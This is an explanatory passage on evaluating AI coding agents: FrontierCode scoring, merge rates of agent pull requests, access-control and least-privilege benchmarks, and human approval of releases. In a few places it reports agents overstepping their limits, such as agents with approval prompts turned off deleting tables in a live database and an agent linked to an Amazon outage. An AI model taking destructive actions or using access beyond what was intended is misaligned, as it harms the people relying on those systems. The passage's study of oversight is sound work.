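Cognition runs each model five times on each task at every available level of reasoning effort and publishes the average score for the level at which the model did best. It also publishes a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker. An agent that produced patch A in three runs and patch B in two would have a pass rate of 60% and a score of 54%. The two figures are usually close. In June 2026, Cognition (2026) reported a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 on all 150 tasks.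 If both figures come from the same runs, patches that cleared the blockers averaged about 93% of the available weight, so the model lost most of its missing points on patches that failed a blocker.

Hidden tests apply the criteria for behaviour. A program also runs the agent's own tests on the old code. They should fail there, because a test that passes before the repair has not detected the fault. Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model adapts the hidden tests when a correct patch uses function names that differ from those in the tests. It also judges matters such as style against the maintainer's written standard. To find weak criteria, the task's author tries to earn a good score with a lazy or wrong solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution and checks that it passes.

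Lu and colleagues report that all this gives a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Elsewhere in the article, the 81% refers to grading errors of every kind, so it is unclear what Cognition measured.

One published task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for the first line of a long warning and then printed the remaining lines straight to the stream. Users would see the same text, so no ordinary test of the output would catch the difference. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The project's maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

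### Three versions in five months

Version 1.0 appeared in June 2026 with three nested sets of tasks: all 150 (Extended), the hardest 100 (Main) and the hardest 50 (Diamond). Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three, scoring 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists only the Main and Extended sets for version 1.1. In that version, a run also scores zero if the agent looked up the solution on the internet, though ordinary reading online is allowed.

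Version 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists 55% more repositories, 43% more blocking criteria and new categories of work, including security patches. The reference solutions change an average of 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both.

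These are the launch scores, with each model at its best reasoning effort. The scores for 1.1 are for the Main set.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
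| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Scores fell between the two versions because Cognition changed the tasks and raised the standard, not because the models got worse, so scores on different versions aren't comparable. The new version separates the models better. The gap between the best and worst of these eight was about 11 points on 1.1 and about 28 on 2.0.

Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% combines clearing the blockers with marks for quality, and the tasks are deliberately hard, so it should not be read as the share of the model's patches that maintainers would merge. FrontierCode simulates maintainer review in the sense that no maintainer looks at the individual patch. Its standard may also be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's checks had found faults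 in the merged change. One merged change contained a security hole that the original reviewers had missed.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells an agent and trains its own models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's new model partly on a FrontierCode 1.1 score within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's, at 64% lower cost. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking them. Still, the scores give little sign of favouritism. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions of the benchmark. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks, that lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

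### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Maintainers also decide whether to accept agents' patches in their ordinary work, and GitHub records the outcomes. The main collection of these records is AIDev, which *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) describes as 932,791 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests with fuller records, from projects that more than 100 GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked.

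*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers the 11,048 closed agent pull requests in AIDev that were made to projects with at least 500 stars. The projects merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites the original AIDev study's finding that agents' pull requests were accepted significantly less often than humans'. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a comparison in which pull requests that developers made with Claude Code were merged less often than the ones the same developers wrote for the same projects.

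The 61% measures something different from METR's result, which looks much worse. On GitHub, an agent or its user can revise a pull request after a comment, and a developer can discard a poor patch before anyone else sees it. A developer can also merge a patch that no second person has reviewed.

Yoshioka and colleagues found that the same account opened and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests and 57.63% of merged human ones. Farrag points out that many agent pull requests are opened under the account of a developer who often works on the project. A self-merge in these cases usually means that the developer accepted work they had requested from the agent, sometimes without a separate review. The developer may have decided carefully, but not independently, as METR's maintainers did.

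Self-merging can also skew the comparison in humans' favor. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for performance problems, found that third parties approve agents' pull requests less often than humans', but that projects merge 95% of approved agent pull requests and 96% of approved human ones. Without third-party approval, 61% of human pull requests were merged, compared with 12% of agents'. In most of those human merges, developers merged their own pull requests.

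At Airbyte, a data-integration project, this produces a striking result:

| Airbyte pull requests in the study | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 162 | 169 |
| Approved by a third party | 17 (10%) | 72 (43%) |
| Merged | 152 (94%) | 71 (42%) |

The agents' code received independent approval about four times as often as code written by people at Airbyte, but it was merged at less than half the rate, because people there mostly merge their own work without waiting for approval. Anyone who compared only the merge rates would conclude that the agents' code was much worse.

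Self-merging is more common for agent pull requests in one study and for human pull requests in the other, probably because of whose account the agents' work is submitted under. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the agent pull requests that Yoshioka and colleagues studied, and developers commonly submit its work under their own names. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to merge their pull requests.

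Even identical patches can have different outcomes. In crewAI, a project for building agents, an agent's pull request deleted two lines to fix a performance problem and stalled while waiting for approval. Four weeks later, a developer opened a pull request that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and it was merged after fourteen. *Merged, Not Measured* reports the same sequence for the other two agent performance fixes in that project. Three cases in one project prove little about GitHub as a whole, but code quality cannot explain the difference in these three.

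Differences between projects also distort pooled figures. A single repository made up 24.8% of the pull requests that Dautovi and Wu scored. They found no suitable human pull request of similar date and size in the same project for 2,194 of 3,760 agent pull requests. Projects that forbid AI contributions are missing from AIDev, and Farrag cites a finding that more popular projects merge agents' work less often. An agent whose users mainly work on small personal projects may therefore have a higher merge rate than a better agent whose users contribute to popular ones.

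The recorded reasons for rejection are only partly about the code. In one hand-annotated sample that Farrag describes, most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from failing builds or tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that the most common causes were failing tests and issues that another pull request had already resolved. Reviewers closed most rejected pull requests without commenting on any line of code. Among those that received review comments, functional failures were the most common reason. For Claude Code, most rejections with a stated reason had to do with the project's circumstances.

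A duplicate pull request may contain excellent code, and an abandoned one may never have been read. So the GitHub figures are good evidence of what happens to agents' contributions in 2025-era projects, but a poor measure of how many were fit to merge. METR's small experiment is a better measure of that, because its reviewers had to read and judge every patch they were given.

### A limit of ability, or missing instructions?

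METR does not treat the gap it found as a limit on what agents can do. Its agents submitted once and received no feedback, whereas the human patches were the final merged versions, including any changes reviewers had requested. METR expects better prompts could remove many of the quality problems.

Projects have unwritten habits, which newcomers learn by getting them wrong. When an agent changed some documentation in Phoenix, a tool for evaluating AI systems, a reviewer replied that another function, already defined in a file the agent had not touched, was the more common choice. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change in this way, and the method misses many such references. The share rose with project size for both agent and human pull requests, and the data showed no robust difference between the two. Agents may be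 missing the same knowledge that human contributors miss.

Written instructions have so far helped less than one would expect if instructions were all that agents lacked. Many projects now keep a context file that explains their conventions to agents. Farrag cites one study in which such files raised costs and barely changed success on benchmarks, and another in which adding one raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others. The second study is more relevant, because benchmarks that grade only with tests would miss most gains in style. FrontierCode supplies guidelines on testing, formatting and style with each task, and the best model still scores below 50% on version 2.0. However, those guidelines omit many of the rubrics' requirements, because Cognition wants to know whether an agent can work them out from the code.

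Comparing models is more informative, because the instructions stay the same while the model changes. On the same tasks and with no extra advice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that maintainers liked better than Claude Opus 4's. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scores more than two and a half times as high as Kimi K3, though some of that gap may come from the harnesses, which vary between models. Still, some models seem better than others at working out what a maintainer would want without being told. Missing instructions also don't easily explain the patches that passed the tests but broke other code or failed to resolve the issue, since the issue itself asked for a working fix.

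The `LOG_WARNING()` patch fits both explanations. One more sentence in the request would probably have prevented the fault, and an experienced C++ programmer might have avoided it without that sentence. In a real project, the maintainer would leave a comment, the agent would change a few lines, and the maintainer would merge the patch. FrontierCode scores it zero, the same as a patch that does not compile.

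How much of the gap would remain after such a comment is unknown and hard to determine from GitHub data. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agent pull requests. This might mean that agents respond badly to feedback, or only that weak agent patches attract more of it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by returning the maintainers' comments to the agent and counting how many rounds of review, and how many minutes of the maintainer's time, each patch needs before it is acceptable. METR suggests a similar comparison, of how long agents and humans take to reach a finished patch. The count of maintainer minutes would be more useful to the shop than either score, because the shop pays for that time when the agent's first attempt at the refund function bypasses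 the payments module.

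## Do benchmarks check who is allowed to do what?

A maintainer may merge a refund function because it uses the payments module and reads well, even though the server accepts the refund command from any customer. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks don't test separately for this fault, but a few security benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do. Their results suggest that agents repair a missing access check fairly well once someone points it out, but seldom add one without being asked.

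The shop needs access control in two places. Its code must let support staff send refunds and prevent customers from doing so. The refund service also needs its own accounts, one with the payment company and one on the database, and these should permit only what the service has to do, a principle security engineers call least privilege. An agent could write a correct check on users and still give the service a key that can send money to any bank account.

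### A permitted request and a forbidden one

The two tests below send the same command to the server. Only the login differs.

| | Permitted request | Forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| Log in as | Support agent | Customer |
| Send to the server | Refund 30 euros on order 1041 | Refund 30 euros on order 1041 |
| Expected reply | Success | Refusal |
| Expected in the accounts | One refund of 30 euros | No refund |
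| Result if the code has no check | Pass | **Fail** |
| Result if the code refuses everyone | **Fail** | Pass |
| Result if the check is right | Pass | Pass |

Functional tests usually resemble those in the left-hand column, because developers write them to show that a feature works. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* that a project's own tests rarely cover the roles and operations involved in an access-control flaw, so they wrote both kinds of test for each flaw in their benchmark.

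The test of a forbidden action has to check the accounts as well as the server's reply, because the reply often doesn't show an unauthorised change. After each attempted change, Liu and colleagues read the database directly. To test for unauthorised reading, they plant an unguessable string in one user's private data, log in as another user and search the reply for it.

They define the two possible errors using P(q), the decision that the shop intends for a request q, and C(q), the decision that its code makes.

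hole: P(q) = deny, but C(q) = allow

over-restriction: P(q) = allow, but C(q) = deny

A good repair fixes the reported vulnerability without blocking any request that the code rightly accepted before. Tests can only sample the possible requests, though, so the pair in the table would not reveal that a warehouse worker can also send refunds.

### Why scanners miss these flaws

Many companies run scanners that search code for known patterns of error. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works for some flaws but not for missing permission checks. In an SQL injection, text typed by a user reaches a database query in a form that can change the query. That is wrong in every application, so an expert can write the rule once for a whole programming language.

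Their contrasting example is a page that returns an invoice. The code checks that the visitor has logged in, then fetches whichever invoice they requested. The code is well formed, and it is correct if the company shares its invoices among all users. But if each invoice belongs to one customer, any customer can read everyone else's by changing the invoice number. At the shop, managers may have agreed years ago, without writing it down, that warehouse workers can refund damaged goods, and no scanner rule could include that agreement.

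Code can also contain a permission check that does nothing. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found one in a business-intelligence platform (*Suspected Until Inspected*). Before deleting an access token, a kind of password for programs, the code checks whether the user may delete tokens belonging to a given owner. But it always enters the current user as the owner, whoever the token really belongs to, and then deletes the token by its number. Any logged-in user who learns another user's token number can therefore delete that token. Yang and colleagues showed the code to a language model and asked for authorisation flaws, and the model reported none. It cited the ineffective check when they asked whether the code restricted the deletion.

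### When the request does not mention security

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a request describes only the functionality they should build. It takes 150 scenarios based on real vulnerabilities and removes the code around each flaw. The agent has to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then check that the code works and replay an attack on it.

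The six models produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and withstood the attack on only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Wu and colleagues also break down this second rate by type of flaw. For access control, it was 18.3% across all six models pooled, and individual models ranged from 12% to 25%. For memory safety, such as not writing past the end of a buffer, the pooled rate was 34.3%. These figures are rough because each of the two groups contains only 24 scenarios, but every model did best on memory safety.

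Wu and colleagues suggest that checking buffer limits is part of writing good code, whereas rules about who may act depend on a policy that the specification never mentions. The missing policy also makes the low score harder to interpret, because an agent may fail by overlooking permissions or by considering them and guessing the wrong rule. A benchmark could separate these two causes by rerunning each task with the access rules written into the request.

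Wu and colleagues ran a weaker version of that experiment, rerunning four models with one added sentence that asked for secure code in general terms. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The reminder hardly changed how often the code worked. It also barely helped with flaws that expose private information, presumably because an agent told to write secure code still doesn't know which data the company considers private.

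The wording of such reminders matters when comparing scores. BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write server applications, has a version of the prompt that names the weaknesses its tests will check. According to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), that prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate of correct and secure applications from 56.1% to 68.6%. Each scenario has one to four security tests, and the benchmark covers 13 types of weakness. An application that passes has resisted a few chosen attacks, which may not include a customer sending the refund command.

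Two other projects point to the same weakness, but neither gives a comparable rate. *BackendForge* (2026), which tests complete server applications by sending them requests from outside, lists authorisation among the things that models still struggle with. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) covers applications that people built largely by describing them to an AI. It found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of those that were publicly deployed, and broken access control was one of the three main areas of risk. Many of these applications are large enough to have many places for a flaw, so the 91% does not show how often an agent gets a single feature wrong.

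### Repairing a hole that someone has found

Agents do much better when they are told that a flaw exists. Liu and colleagues collected 46 disclosed access-control flaws from six web applications, including a medical records system and a note-taking service. They gave each model a description of each flaw and the steps for exploiting it, but no internet access. A repair counted only if the forbidden request failed and the permitted one still worked.

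Claude Code with Opus 4.8 repaired 79.0% of the flaws on average over three runs, and Codex with GPT-5.5 repaired 76.8%. Claude Code's runs ranged from 71.7% to 84.8%. Opus 4.8 repaired only 30.4% when it had to write each patch in one reply from a few chosen files, partly because more than half of those patches were too badly formatted to apply. When Liu and colleagues let it correct formatting errors and request other files, it repaired 75.4%.

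Across all models and set-ups, 2,735 patches applied and compiled. The tests sorted them as follows.

| Forbidden request | Permitted request | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Works | 1,925 |
| Still succeeds | Works | 588 |
| Refused | Fails | 169 |
| Still succeeds | Fails | 53 |

A grader that ran only the permitted-request test would have accepted 2,513 of these patches. Of those, 588 (23%) did not fix the access-control flaw, even though every model had been told it was repairing one. The 23% combines results from strong and weak set-ups, so it should not be read as the error rate of a current agent.

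Five of the projects' 46 official patches also failed at least one of the tests. In OpenEMR, a medical records system, a patient could open another patient's appointment by changing a number in the request. The official patch searched for the appointment in the patient's own list, but treated position zero, the first place in the list, as "not found". This stopped the attack but also locked patients out of their own first appointment. OpenEMR took almost two years to correct the error, although a single test of a permitted request, using a patient with one appointment, would have caught it.

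### Searching an application for unknown holes

Duarte and colleagues built ABSENTIA to make language models search systematically for flaws. Agents first map an application's routes, the addresses at which its server accepts requests. For each route, an agent then lists the guarantees the code should provide, looks for the lines that enforce them, and tries to describe a request that would break one. If it succeeds, it reports a flaw.

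They tested ABSENTIA on 30 flaws that 25 open-source projects had disclosed since 2025. (Duarte's group and Liu's both call their benchmark BAC-Bench, but the sets are different.) ABSENTIA, running on the open-weight model MiniMax-2.5, found 19 of the 30. For 17 of those, it also correctly did not report the flaw in the repaired version. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used scanners, found none of the 30, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings on the same code.

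The same model working without ABSENTIA's procedure found three flaws. It had 200 turns for each application but used 59 on average, and usually reported that it was finished. When Duarte and colleagues made it go through the routes one by one, it found 18, so most of the improvement came from covering every route. Using a stronger model helped less. Of the 27 flaws whose routes were on the map, Claude Sonnet 5 found 22 and MiniMax-2.5 found 19.

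The reports still need checking. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed 51% of the reports it sampled. In a smaller blind check of ABSENTIA's reports, a security researcher on the team confirmed 42% and Opus confirmed 50%. ABSENTIA produces about 77 reports per application, which would take nearly thirteen hours to read at ten minutes each. The computing cost is small by comparison, at a median of 44 dollars per application.

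Yang and colleagues tried to rely less on a model's judgment. In their system, FLINT, a model lists the places where an application accesses stored data and the checks meant to protect them. An ordinary program then traces where each value in a check comes from and determines whether the check runs before the data access. The model can flag code on its own, but code is cleared only if the program has verified a check. For the access token, the program rejected the check because no part of it came from the stored token.

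On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions. The same language model flagged 46.7% when it read the same code without FLINT. Yang and colleagues also found 112 previously unknown, exploitable flaws in open-source applications, including Gitea, Grafana and Strapi, and disclosed them to the developers. These results can't be ranked against ABSENTIA's, because Duarte and colleagues searched whole applications for particular known flaws, while Yang and colleagues' paired test starts from code that contains one.

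### Accounts that can do more than they need

The refund service's own accounts need a similar pair of tests. With the key the agent set up, the service should be able to refund an order, but an attempt to change a supplier's bank details should fail. Functional tests again cover only what should work, so a key with full administrator rights passes all of them.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can work out the right limits for themselves. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 command-line tasks. For each task, the model must state which files an agent may read, change or run. Programs then check whether the task still works under those permissions and whether an attack succeeds.

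Models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that it didn't, so telling them to be more careful would probably correct one error at the expense of the other. With more reasoning time, each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first walk through the task to list everything it needed, then examine each permission separately. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict.

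AuthBench concerns files, but a refund service in production would more often need cloud roles, for which the evidence is less direct. Companies commonly describe their servers, networks and roles in text files from which a cloud provider builds them. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 such files written by models and 634 written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per component. In 52 of the 100 scenarios, the prompt included an insecure requirement, such as an open login port. Without those, the models' files still had at least 2.4 times as many warnings. Shaw's counts cover misconfigurations of every kind, so they don't show how often an access role was too broad.

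Checking that a configuration file works reveals little about whether its permissions are secure. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested seven models on files for Terraform, a common tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, and found that valid syntax, a workable plan and secure settings were partly independent of one another. People often fail to restrict permissions too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) studied real cloud applications made up of many small functions and found that only 52 of them, or 6.6%, gave each function its own permissions, as security guidance recommends.

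Grading is also harder because the smallest sufficient set of permissions may not be unique. Suppose the payment company offers one permission that covers every kind of payment in a single shop, and another that covers only refunds but in all the owner's shops. Either would let the refund function work, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this problem in about 30% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2% of tasks using Google's. A grader that compares an agent's choice with one reference answer would mark some equally defensible choices as wrong. Ranking permissions by level doesn't solve the problem, because Microsoft's scale puts a permission that reaches 11 operations on the same level as one that reaches 355.

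The agent that writes the code also needs limits. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that evaluators nearly always run agents in permissive environments, while companies restrict agents' access to files, networks and administrator rights. It reran 12 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 under such restrictions and found that the effect on success and cost varied by model. A buyer who compares agents by scores from an open sandbox may therefore choose one that does worse under the company's own rules.

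### What a person adds to an access review

In an access review, a security engineer and the system's owner check who can do what and decide whether it is right. They know things that aren't in the code, such as, at the shop, that temporary warehouse workers might share one login, so a permission for "the warehouse" goes to people whose names nobody has recorded. They can also ask the head of finance whether a rule is still in force.

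The owner is also accountable for the decision. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe three developers who had turned off the approval prompts on their coding agents, which also had passwords to the company's live database. Two of the agents deleted temporary tables that the developers had made there for the purpose. No harm resulted, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped an agent from deleting a table of customer records. Salomon and colleagues recommend keeping a written record of such a risk, with a named person who must fix or accept it, an expiry date for any exception, and proof that the fix worked. They work for a security company and offer a single case rather than a measurement. Still, a model could fill in the rest of that record but could not supply a person who is accountable for the loss.

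Automated review can take over much of the reading and nearly all of the repeated testing. The applications that Duarte and colleagues searched had a median of 220 routes. With five kinds of user, an application of that size needs 1,100 decisions about who may do what, and few companies would write them all out by hand. An agent could draft these rules from the code, and the owner could correct those that involve money or private data. After every change, a server could test each rule with one permitted request and one forbidden request.

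The owner's corrections are the hardest part to automate, because a model that drafts the rules from existing code will tend to assume the code does what the shop wants. If an agent wrote a refund function that lets warehouse workers send refunds, another agent reading that function may list this as the rule, and the tests generated from the list will then pass. ABSENTIA partly protects against this, because its agents also read the data model behind a route and work out how the application generally decides who may see which records. That helps only if the data model and those general access rules reflect what the shop intends. In an application that agents wrote from the start, they may rest on the same wrong guess.

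## Who approves a release, and can a benchmark include them?

A refund function can be clearly written and correctly block customers from using it, but still be wrong for the shop. It might refund delivery charges that the shop meant to keep, or go live while the shop is preparing its year-end accounts. Someone with authority over the money has to approve the release, and none of the nine benchmarks compared earlier includes such a person.

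### What an approver decides

The decision to approve a release depends partly on what the shop wanted. If support and finance made different assumptions about the delivery charge, tests won't show the difference, because whoever wrote them had to choose one assumption.

Something similar happens in open-source projects. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, read 60 pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub. The projects had not merged 30 of them. Of those 30, ten failed mainly because reviewers disagreed with the design, three because of a process or policy, and only two because of the automated checks. The sample was small and partly hand-picked, so the proportions may not hold for GitHub as a whole.

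An approver also weighs risks that depend more on the business than on the code. The head of finance might approve the refund function in December, accepting some extra fraud because slow refunds lose customers then, but reject it in January. A lawyer might ask whether the shop is allowed to keep the delivery charge. The approval also determines who is accountable if money goes missing after release.

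### Separation of duties

In many regulated businesses, someone other than the author must approve each change, so that no individual controls a process from end to end. DORA describes this rule, called separation or segregation of duties, as a common regulatory requirement. Compliance managers typically also need evidence that somebody authorised every change.

The rule guards against dishonesty as well as mistakes. A developer who could write and release payment code alone could send small refunds to a private account and delete the line of code that records them. If a second person had to approve the release, the fraud would succeed only if that person colluded or missed the change.

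A team can meet this requirement without a committee. DORA recommends ordinary peer review, with comments and approvals recorded on the team's development platform. At the shop, an auditor could then look up who opened the refund pull request and who approved it.

An agent makes it harder to say who the author is. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write the refund function, reads the result and approves it. If the agent counts as the author, a second party has checked the work, but if it counts as a tool, the developer has approved their own work. To prevent fraud, it makes more sense to treat the agent as a tool, because a dishonest developer could have asked it for dishonest code.

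### Do approval boards make releases safer?

In addition to peer review, many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote them. DORA's 2019 research found that approval by such boards or by senior managers made delivery performance worse. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change failure rate. It did find support for the idea that boards could do harm by slowing approval, which leads teams to release larger batches less often, and large batches are more likely to fail.

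The 2018 book *Accelerate*, from the same research programme, also reported that outside approval "had no correlation with change fail rate" (quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*). According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found the boards largely ineffective as a control.

These findings are correlations. DORA says that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals, so some companies may have strict boards because their releases were already failing. That would make the boards look worse than they are.

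Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no relation between sending every change to a board and either availability or change failure rate, but it did find that effective change management went with much better availability. The problem seems to be that every change gets the same treatment and that people far from the code are asked to find its faults. DORA would still have boards make business decisions, such as whether to release early and accept more risk. The head of finance has roughly that role in the refund function.

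### How often projects merge agents' work without review

The DORA findings from 2018 and 2019 predate coding agents. The best evidence on approval of agents' work comes from Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They sampled 3,000 public GitHub projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, and retrieved the histories of 2,860 up to February 2026. The share of all merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. For human pull requests, it stayed at about 14%.

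Large projects dominate a pooled figure like this one, so Agarwal and colleagues also calculated a rate for each project in each month:

no-review rate = merged agent pull requests with no human review ÷ all merged agent pull requests

They then took the median of these rates, which gives a project with two pull requests as much weight as one with two thousand. Five invented projects show how much the measures can differ.

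| Project | Agent pull requests merged | With no human review | No-review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The pooled rate is 81% because project A supplies most of the pull requests, but the median project's rate is 0%. One project in five merged all its agents' work without review.

In the real data, the median share of pull requests that a project merged without review was close to 0% in every month, for both agents and humans, so at least half of the projects reviewed nearly everything from the start. The share of projects that merged all their agent pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The pooled decline therefore comes from a minority of projects, though not only from a few very busy ones. Even in that 13%, a person may have pressed the merge button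 without leaving a review.

The reviewer's identity matters more for separation of duties. This table averages each project's rate over the whole period, including the early months when many agent pull requests went unreviewed.

| Human review of a merged pull request | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only by the pull request's author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
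| By one other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| By several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "author" of an agent pull request is usually the developer who asked for the work. If the agent counts as a tool, that developer is not an independent reviewer, and only 25.4% of agent pull requests had one, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is independent, and the agent figure rises to 65.5%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. A company that must prove separation of duties has to choose one, and the lower figure is the safer guide.

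The records also contain little evidence of how carefully anyone read the code. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented less. More pull requests could be getting a review while each review gets shallower.

Projects seem to choose what to review according to risk. Those that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. The unreviewed share of human changes varied only between 8% and 14%.

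Public projects may be a poor guide to companies, which publish less about their approvals. The Decoder reports that AI now generates 75% of new code at Google and that human developers then review it. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure approval, because an engineer who steers an agent may be the only person who sees the change, and a change that no one steered may still get a full review.

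### Sign-off after Amazon's outages

In December 2025, an outage in one region hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that Amazon normally required. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

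Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said that a misconfigured role had allowed the fault, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Whichever account of the cause is right, a second approver would have had a chance to stop the change.

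A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after more than 22,000 users reported an outage of Amazon's shop and app. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on an internal email about new guardrails, under which senior engineers would sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The newspaper also reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before a meeting (Fortune, 2026).

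Amazon rejected most of this. It acknowledged one incident involving AI tools, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If that rule applied to all changes to those systems, it would not contradict Amazon's denial, which mentions only engineers working with AI tools. The newspapers relied on internal documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon sells the AI tools involved, so outsiders can't settle how far AI was to blame. A rule that applies only to AI-written code would not have covered the engineer's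 action in the March incident, because by Amazon's account the agent only gave advice and wrote no code.

### Stand-ins for stakeholders

A benchmark can reproduce some of what approvers contribute. For example, a second model can play the head of support, with instructions to reveal facts missing from the written request, such as the shop's policy on delivery charges, only when asked. This tests whether an agent notices that a request is incomplete and asks a useful question. But the simulated head of support always knows the answer, while the real one may never have thought about delivery charges and may change their mind after seeing the button or hearing from finance.

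Another design gives the agent several proposals for the same job and compares its choice with the one a real manager made. This tests judgment before anyone writes code, and it is simple to grade. But the manager's choice isn't necessarily the best one. The manager may have picked a proposal because it was cheap or because a trusted colleague wrote it, and the agent may not be able to know that.

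Maintainers can also write down their criteria in advance, as they do for FrontierCode. Such criteria capture a project's real standards better than an invented stakeholder would, but a maintainer reviewing a pull request can object to problems nobody anticipated. MLOps-Bench comes closest to formal approval, but the approval is only a status recorded in a file.

Accountability is missing from all of these. A simulated head of finance bears no real consequences, even if the evaluator cuts its budget after a bad release. Much of a real approver's responsibility also comes after a benchmark run would have ended, when someone has to repay customers, answer the auditor and decide whether to change the rules.

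Accountability probably also affects the review itself. In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, some developers argue that people review more carefully when their team doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that a simulated approver behaves like a real one.

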